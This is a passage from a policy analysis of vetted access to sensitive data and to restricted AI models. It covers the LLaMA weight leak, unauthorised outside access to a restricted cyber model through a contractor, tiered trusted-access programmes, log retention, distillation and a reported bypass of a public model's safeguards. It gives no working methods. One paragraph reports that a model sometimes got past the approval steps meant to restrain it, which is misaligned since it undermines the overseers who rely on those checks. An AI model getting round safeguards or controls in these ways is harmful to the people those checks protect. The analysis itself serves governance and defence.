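The usual response is to punish people less for reporting and more for keeping quiet. Reducing the penalty for reporting (*R*) is much more effective than raising the penalty for silence (*S*). If the penalty for reporting a mistake is only a day of retraining, then at the same 10% chance of discovery, a suspension of more than ten days makes silence the worse choice. NIH later took a step in this direction by becoming more lenient towards people who report themselves. The UK Data Service may also give lighter penalties for unintentional breaches that people report and promptly correct, and it treats failure to report as a separate violation.

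A reporting deadline can discourage reports if it starts at the incident rather than at its discovery. The University of Surrey's *Security usage policy for SRS secure suites* (2024) imposes a six-month ban, which can become permanent, on users who do not report a suspected breach within 24 hours of the incident. Someone who discovers on Monday that data leaked on Friday has missed the deadline and so has a reason not to report the leak. NIH's agreement avoids this by counting the 24 hours from when someone identifies the incident.

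Leniency also has drawbacks. If reporting a mistake always removes the penalty, people have less reason to avoid making one, and a deliberate offender who expects to be caught can avoid the penalty by confessing first. Limiting leniency to honest mistakes addresses the second problem, but researchers must then trust the data holder to believe them. It is unknown whether NIH's leniency has led to more reports, because GAO does not say how many of the 40 violations were reported by the researchers themselves. NIH could answer part of this question by publishing that number every year.

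### Who can be held responsible

Vetting contributes to punishment by establishing whom to punish. The lead researcher and the institution are both parties to NIH's data use agreement. The institution certifies that the description of the research is truthful and that the lead researcher is under no known sanctions, so a suspension may still affect a researcher who changes employers, if the new employer learns of it. In American law, the Title 44 offence applies only to people who have sworn to protect the data, so the oath at the end of the vetting process exposes them to criminal liability.

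A British or American court may be unable to punish a researcher abroad, but a data holder can still cut off the researcher's institution, as UK Biobank did with three institutions in China. The threat of losing access works only on people who already have it. NIH has rejected all new requests from countries of concern since April 2024, so it has given up most of its leverage over researchers there. It keeps some over those it had already approved, whose renewals it was still considering when GAO reported.

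People who resign can also escape some penalties. Suspension has little effect on someone who has finished with research, and an employer cannot dismiss someone who has already left. Census researchers remain criminally liable after they resign, because Title 13 covers former staff. NIH requires researchers to close their projects before they change institutions, but the earlier case of the user who downloaded the data again shows that researchers can forget or ignore this rule. Institutions can also escape penalties if they close. Global Data Review's *Children’s data breach reveals potential UK enforcement gap* (2022) describes an employment screening company that a government ministry had improperly given access to children's data. Britain's privacy regulator had to end its investigation when the company was dissolved.

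Collaborators without an institution are the hardest to hold responsible. NIH's agreement requires every outside collaborator to apply separately through their own institution, so people without one cannot apply. If an approved researcher shares the data with such a person anyway, that person has signed no agreement and has no access for NIH to suspend. NIH could penalise Pesta, but it had no comparable way to penalise the collaborator who refused to destroy the data. A law like the British ones, which covers people who receive information indirectly, would help only if the records identified someone, and coded genetic records often do not obviously identify anyone.

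## Vetted access to AI models

A developer can lose control of an AI model once someone else has a copy, just as with a dataset. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, change it or pass it on. The developer cannot see what they do or switch the model off, so suspending their access achieves little.

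A hosted model stays on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Users send it requests and receive answers, so the developer can log the requests, limit usage and close accounts. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google offer their most capable models this way.

These companies also limit what hosted models will do for the public. They train the models to refuse some requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, that block requests and answers that look dangerous. A trusted-access programme gives people who pass certain checks access to a restricted model or relaxes the safeguards for them. Sometimes the public and vetted users get the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1, which is on general sale, is the same model as Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company reserves for vetted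 users.

| | Downloaded data or weights | Data in a secure research environment | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder see how people use it? | No | Yes, if someone reads the logs | Yes, if the developer keeps logs and someone reads them |
| Can the holder end access? | No, because copies remain | Yes | Yes |
| What checks apply to what leaves? | None | Staff or software inspect exports | Classifiers screen answers, usually less strictly for vetted users |
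| What can an approved person keep? | Everything | Results that passed inspection | Every answer they received |

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and began vetting applicants for access to the weights. Academic, government and industry researchers could apply, and had to accept a non-commercial licence. Within about a week somebody had posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the files were already on a file-sharing network where people who download a file also supply it to others. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

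Nobody appears to have established publicly who leaked the weights. An approved researcher may have shared them, or someone may have lied to get approved. Stricter checks might have delayed the leak, but they would have had to work on every recipient, because one leaked copy was enough for the weights to spread. In July 2023 Meta stopped relying on vetting and let almost anyone download LLaMA's successor.

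LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and nobody seems to have traced a major harm to the leak. The case is good evidence of how quickly weights spread after one person shares them, but it does not show how much damage a more dangerous model would do.

### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that the company had offered it to a group of large technology and security firms and to roughly 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The recipients were to use it only for defence, under a scheme called Project Glasswing.

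Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos on the same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that they belonged to a private online chat group and that one of them worked for Anthropic as a contractor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that they used the model for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Both articles rely on a single Bloomberg report.

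Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a contractor's environment. It initially found no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or compromised its own systems. It does not seem to have published a final account.

If the reports are right, the outsiders got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, whose staff were not on the list of partners, and none of the organisations that Anthropic had selected was at fault. A developer that vets its customers carefully therefore also has to count its contractors among the people with access.

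The group reportedly still had access about two weeks after it got in. Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company learned of the problem from journalists. Hosting a model lets the developer detect an intruder, though its staff may still miss one. It also lets the developer lock the intruder out, which Meta could not do with LLaMA.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". Invented figures can illustrate his reasoning. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance per year of lending, losing or misusing their access, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 2.5% among 25 people, 7% among 75 and 95% among 3,000. Lindner also concluded that China must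 already have the model, but offered no direct evidence.

### What the companies check and unlock

By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all ran trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for people who test systems by attacking them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, which the company introduced in October. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes a single scheme for organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications firms.

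OpenAI and Anthropic also run programmes for biology. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind family of life sciences models has a Discovery tier for everyday work and a Research tier for frontier work, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Anthropic's public Fable models block professional biology and drug development queries, according to *Expanding support for scientists*. Life scientists can instead apply to use Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research, through a programme Anthropic developed with the US government.

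| Programme | Who can apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, intended use and, for individuals, a physical security key | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not on Astra, the most capable |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | The same kinds of facts, with stronger verification | Specialised cyber models and fewer refusals on Astra |
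| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | Defensive work such as malware analysis |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Evidence of a real testing team, and stronger security controls | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
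| Google Fairwind | Organisations | Security history and record of ethical conduct | A version of Gemini for cybersecurity |
| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | Organisations and US university labs | The organisation's identity and intended research | Discovery or Research models |

Most of these checks establish identity, affiliation and professional need. An outside testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw, or an accreditation in its own name. An in-house team can use its members' certifications or a redacted test report as part of its evidence. Such documents show that applicants do this work and have careers to lose, which helps deter misuse. They don't show that applicants are honest, and they also show that applicants have the skills to carry out an attack.

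Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. By comparison, an economist who wants US Census records waits at least three or four months. Applicants whom Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days. This is sensible for an honest firm that sent the wrong document, but it also lets a dishonest firm try again with better evidence.

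Companies leave much of the vetting of individuals to employers. An organisation seeking Red Team Access must attest that it carries out background checks and controls the devices its staff use. For OpenAI's general models, the contract in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks customers to confirm that they have ways to report misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks "where appropriate" and a named person responsible for insider threats. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that OpenAI also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access. Like the institutional backing that NIH demands, these requirements depend on the employer keeping its promises, though they specify in more detail what the institution should do.

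### What they log and how access ends

Anthropic requires participants in its cyber programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the default period for Mythos models as 30 days. That may be long enough to catch a burst of attacks, but insiders can go undetected for months or years. If a customer's employee misuses the model in January and the victim discovers the break-in in June, the ordinary logs may have been deleted, unless Anthropic kept the suspicious exchanges longer.

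Some Anthropic customers have an exemption from data retention. The company is replacing this with a system that keeps the logs on servers the customer controls. Software still looks for misuse, but by default the customer does any human review. This protects trade secrets and unpublished research, and the customer knows its own projects better than Anthropic does. However, an employer may have to decide whether to report its own staff, knowing that it could lose access if it does. Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak does not include an exemption from data retention, though customers can arrange one separately. Google requires partners to track which employees have access and how they use it.

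OpenAI gives organisations approved for its Research biology tier stronger models and less monitoring than those approved for its Discovery tier. This makes sense if the extra review for Research reliably identifies trustworthy organisations and if close monitoring would interrupt frontier work. But the arrangement relies on vetting in place of some monitoring, and vetting cannot detect an employee who turns to misuse later.

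Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's biology contract lets the company suspend or terminate access without a refund, treats false statements in the application as a breach of contract, and requires the customer to pay third-party claims arising from misuse of its logins. The customer must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours, though it is unclear whether that period starts when the incident happens or when someone discovers it. Neither company sets out a scale of penalties like the UK Data Service's, so an approved user can't tell in advance whether a minor breach would lead to a warning or a permanent ban.

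### Why developers want to know who is asking

Developers defend vetting mainly by arguing that good and bad uses of a model can look identical. Anthropic writes in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the capabilities that help a security team find and fix a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a request for working code that demonstrates a published flaw. A defender needs this code to confirm that a repair works, but a criminal could use it to attack companies that have not made the repair. The standard model refused the request, while the same model with trusted access wrote the code. No classifier could tell from the request alone whether it came from a defender or a criminal, because the words are the same.

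Without that context, a company must either block many honest people or let some dishonest ones through. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have had a high share of their requests refused. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes the same trade-off in biology. The company began with a very broad classifier, then worked to reduce both mistaken blocks and missed dangers.

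How much access vetted users get depends heavily on their tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with a set of advanced requests, such as requests for help bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
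| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

On these requests, the Blue tier hardly differs from ordinary access, so a criminal who fooled only the lighter checks would gain little of the most dangerous help. Almost all the risk in this test lies with the smaller group that passes the stricter checks. But the test measures only whether a model complied, not how often real users with bad intentions make such requests or how well the monitoring catches them.

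Developers also argue that defenders need a head start. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to developers with less interest in safety. If so, defenders with early access could repair software before attackers have comparable tools. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that the programme's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Mozilla said it had used the model to identify and patch 271 in its Firefox browser. These are good reasons to give defenders the model, but they are not evidence that the checks kept attackers out.

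Controlled access also has support beyond the companies that sell the models. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which sets out an approach for biology.

### When vetting replaces other safeguards

The most important difference between vetted access to sensitive data and vetted access to AI models is that AI developers often relax their other controls for people who pass the vetting. If OpenAI wrongly trusts an applicant for Daybreak Red, the model will provide help that it would otherwise refuse. At the Census Bureau, output checks may still stop a wrongly trusted economist from exporting confidential records.

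Anthropic still forbids extortion, election interference and physical damage in every tier, and OpenAI said in May that it still blocked vetted users from stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems. But the boundary is hard to enforce. In one example OpenAI gave in August, only the newest cyber model would write a tool to decrypt the login data that a browser stores. Such a tool could help a tester check a company's defences or a thief take over accounts.

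OpenAI says that wider access requires more confidence about who is using the model, what systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Vetting mostly establishes only who the user is. A certified tester with an honest employer can still attack a former employer's network. Anthropic asks red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this confirmation, too, is the applicant's own assurance.

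Developers could use a technical control to answer the other two questions for many tests. Website owners already place a particular file on a domain to prove to other online services that they control it. A developer could ask testers to do the same, or have the system's owner register it, and then prevent the model from connecting to anything else. The limits on an approved user would then depend less on the user's promise, although the control would not cover code that the user copies and runs elsewhere.

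Vetting also does not prevent harm that the user did not intend. Unlike data, an AI model working as an agent can run programs and connect to other computers. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from both misuse and misalignment, where the model pursues something its user did not want. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 could still sometimes bypass the approval steps meant to restrain it. An honest tester's request for a permitted test could therefore lead to damage outside that test. OpenAI advises customers to run such work on isolated systems and to have the agent's actions reviewed before it takes them, which helps whether the model or the person makes the mistake.

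### Many people behind one approval

Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of people an organisation can include in Defense Access, and on its Team plan, approval covers every user. Administrators can add people without a new application. For the two higher tiers, Anthropic caps the number of people and restricts access to the team named in the application. The caps reduce the risk in any one organisation, but the total risk still grows as the programme grows. If 200 organisations each gave access to 75 people, and one person in 10,000 deliberately misused their access each year, we would expect about three cases every two years.

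Some of these people may never appear in the application. An employee could lend an account to a colleague, as people at two Chinese hospitals apparently did before UK Biobank's records appeared for sale. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key, which makes it harder to share an account with someone in another country but not with someone in the same office. Anthropic requires organisations to replace, at least every seven days, the digital keys that programs use to reach its models, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026 its Defense tier no longer accepts long-lived keys, and the higher tiers already require organisations to turn them off.

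Customers may also want to use the model on behalf of other people. OpenAI bans this in Daybreak and refers such customers to a separate partner programme. Google bans partners from sharing or selling access. Anthropic allows a security firm to serve clients if the firm gets separate approval, its staff operate the model, and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. This is a reasonable compromise because many small organisations have no security team, but Anthropic then depends on the firm to know its clients.

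### Answers that nobody can take back

Closing an account stops future requests, but the user can still keep, copy and use any instructions or working code they have already obtained. Revoking access therefore protects better against misuse that needs many sessions than against a single dangerous answer.

In cybersecurity, defenders can sometimes undo part of the damage by repairing the software. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in Chrome and reported it to Google, which fixed it. Anyone who had secretly learned of the flaw could then use it only against people who had not updated their browsers. Nobody can protect every person against a new pathogen in the same way. A developer can therefore rely more on monitoring users and revoking access for cyber work than for the most dangerous biological knowledge, which it has to prevent the model from providing at all.

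Trusted access also creates new sensitive data. OpenAI reported finding more than 400 flaws in one widely used operating system, each of which could give users more control of a computer than they should have. Until the software's makers repair the flaws, a list of them is valuable to criminals and spies, and an employee who steals the list doesn't need the model to find them. An approved organisation therefore has to protect its results as carefully as its access to the model.

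### Other routes to the same capability

Refusing an applicant helps only if they cannot get the same capability elsewhere. If the public and restricted versions are the same model, they can try to bypass the public version's safeguards. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic then trained a classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That rate doesn't show how the safeguards would perform against an unknown technique.

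People can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities without its weights by distillation, which means collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts and can then release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. Identity checks make fake accounts harder to create, so vetting may help here even though it doesn't assess anyone's character. It works less well against a real company that collects answers through a genuine account.

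The abilities that companies restrict also change over time. Shortly before Anthropic released Fable 5, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* stated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to make Mythos-level cyber abilities generally available. A few months later, Anthropic let the public use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, but not to write code that exploits them. It also reported that its cyber safeguards intervened about 60% less often in an average coding session. As classifiers become more precise, companies can offer more abilities without vetting, and restricted programmes can focus on the requests that remain ambiguous.

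New models can also lead developers to narrow access. In April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI was moving from restricting what models could do to verifying users, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By September it had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated "Critical" for cyber capability, the first model to reach that level. Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. OpenAI evidently did not think the checks it had accepted for a less dangerous model were enough for this one.

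### Who decides who is trusted

The companies that vet applicants also profit from admitting them. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Google offers Fairwind to a group that includes its cloud customers, according to its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted in July that Google had published no criteria for choosing who could use an earlier cyber model. Companies do have a reason to be careful, because admitting a criminal would hurt them, and OpenAI states that buying a contract does not guarantee approval. But outsiders cannot check whether large customers face the same scrutiny as small ones.

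Government involvement removes some of that conflict but creates others. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today reports that Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Its checks had not collected users' nationality. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that two weeks later the government allowed a small group of defenders to use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approved. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but opposed making it the long-term default.

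An intelligence agency may know that a company is a front for a foreign state when OpenAI does not, so government review can improve vetting. Vetting by nationality alone is cruder because it excludes honest defenders abroad, whose software Americans may also use, and does not stop an American employee from lending out an account.

### What the companies could publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe rules on their programme pages but give no totals for applications, refusals, withdrawn access or misuse by approved users. The available numbers, such as Glasswing's roughly 200 partners, show how many organisations a company has admitted or plans to admit, so they can't be used to calculate even the rate of recorded violations. The Mythos Preview incident would not necessarily count towards that rate, because the people involved were not approved users of the programme.

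Anthropic should find it easier than NIH to produce better figures. Applicants it refuses may keep using its public models, so it can still observe many of them. If vetting selects well, refused applicants should attempt forbidden acts more often than approved applicants do. Reviewers would have to count only acts that the rules prohibit in every tier, such as extortion, because an honest tester's ordinary work can resemble an attack. They would also need to judge the requests without knowing whether the user had been approved or refused.

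If 1% of approved accounts and 3% of refused ones made such requests, reviewers would need about 770 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result would be somewhat biased, since refused applicants may behave carefully while they prepare to reapply, and the worst of them may move to another company's model. The comparison would also leave out customers whose data the company does not keep.
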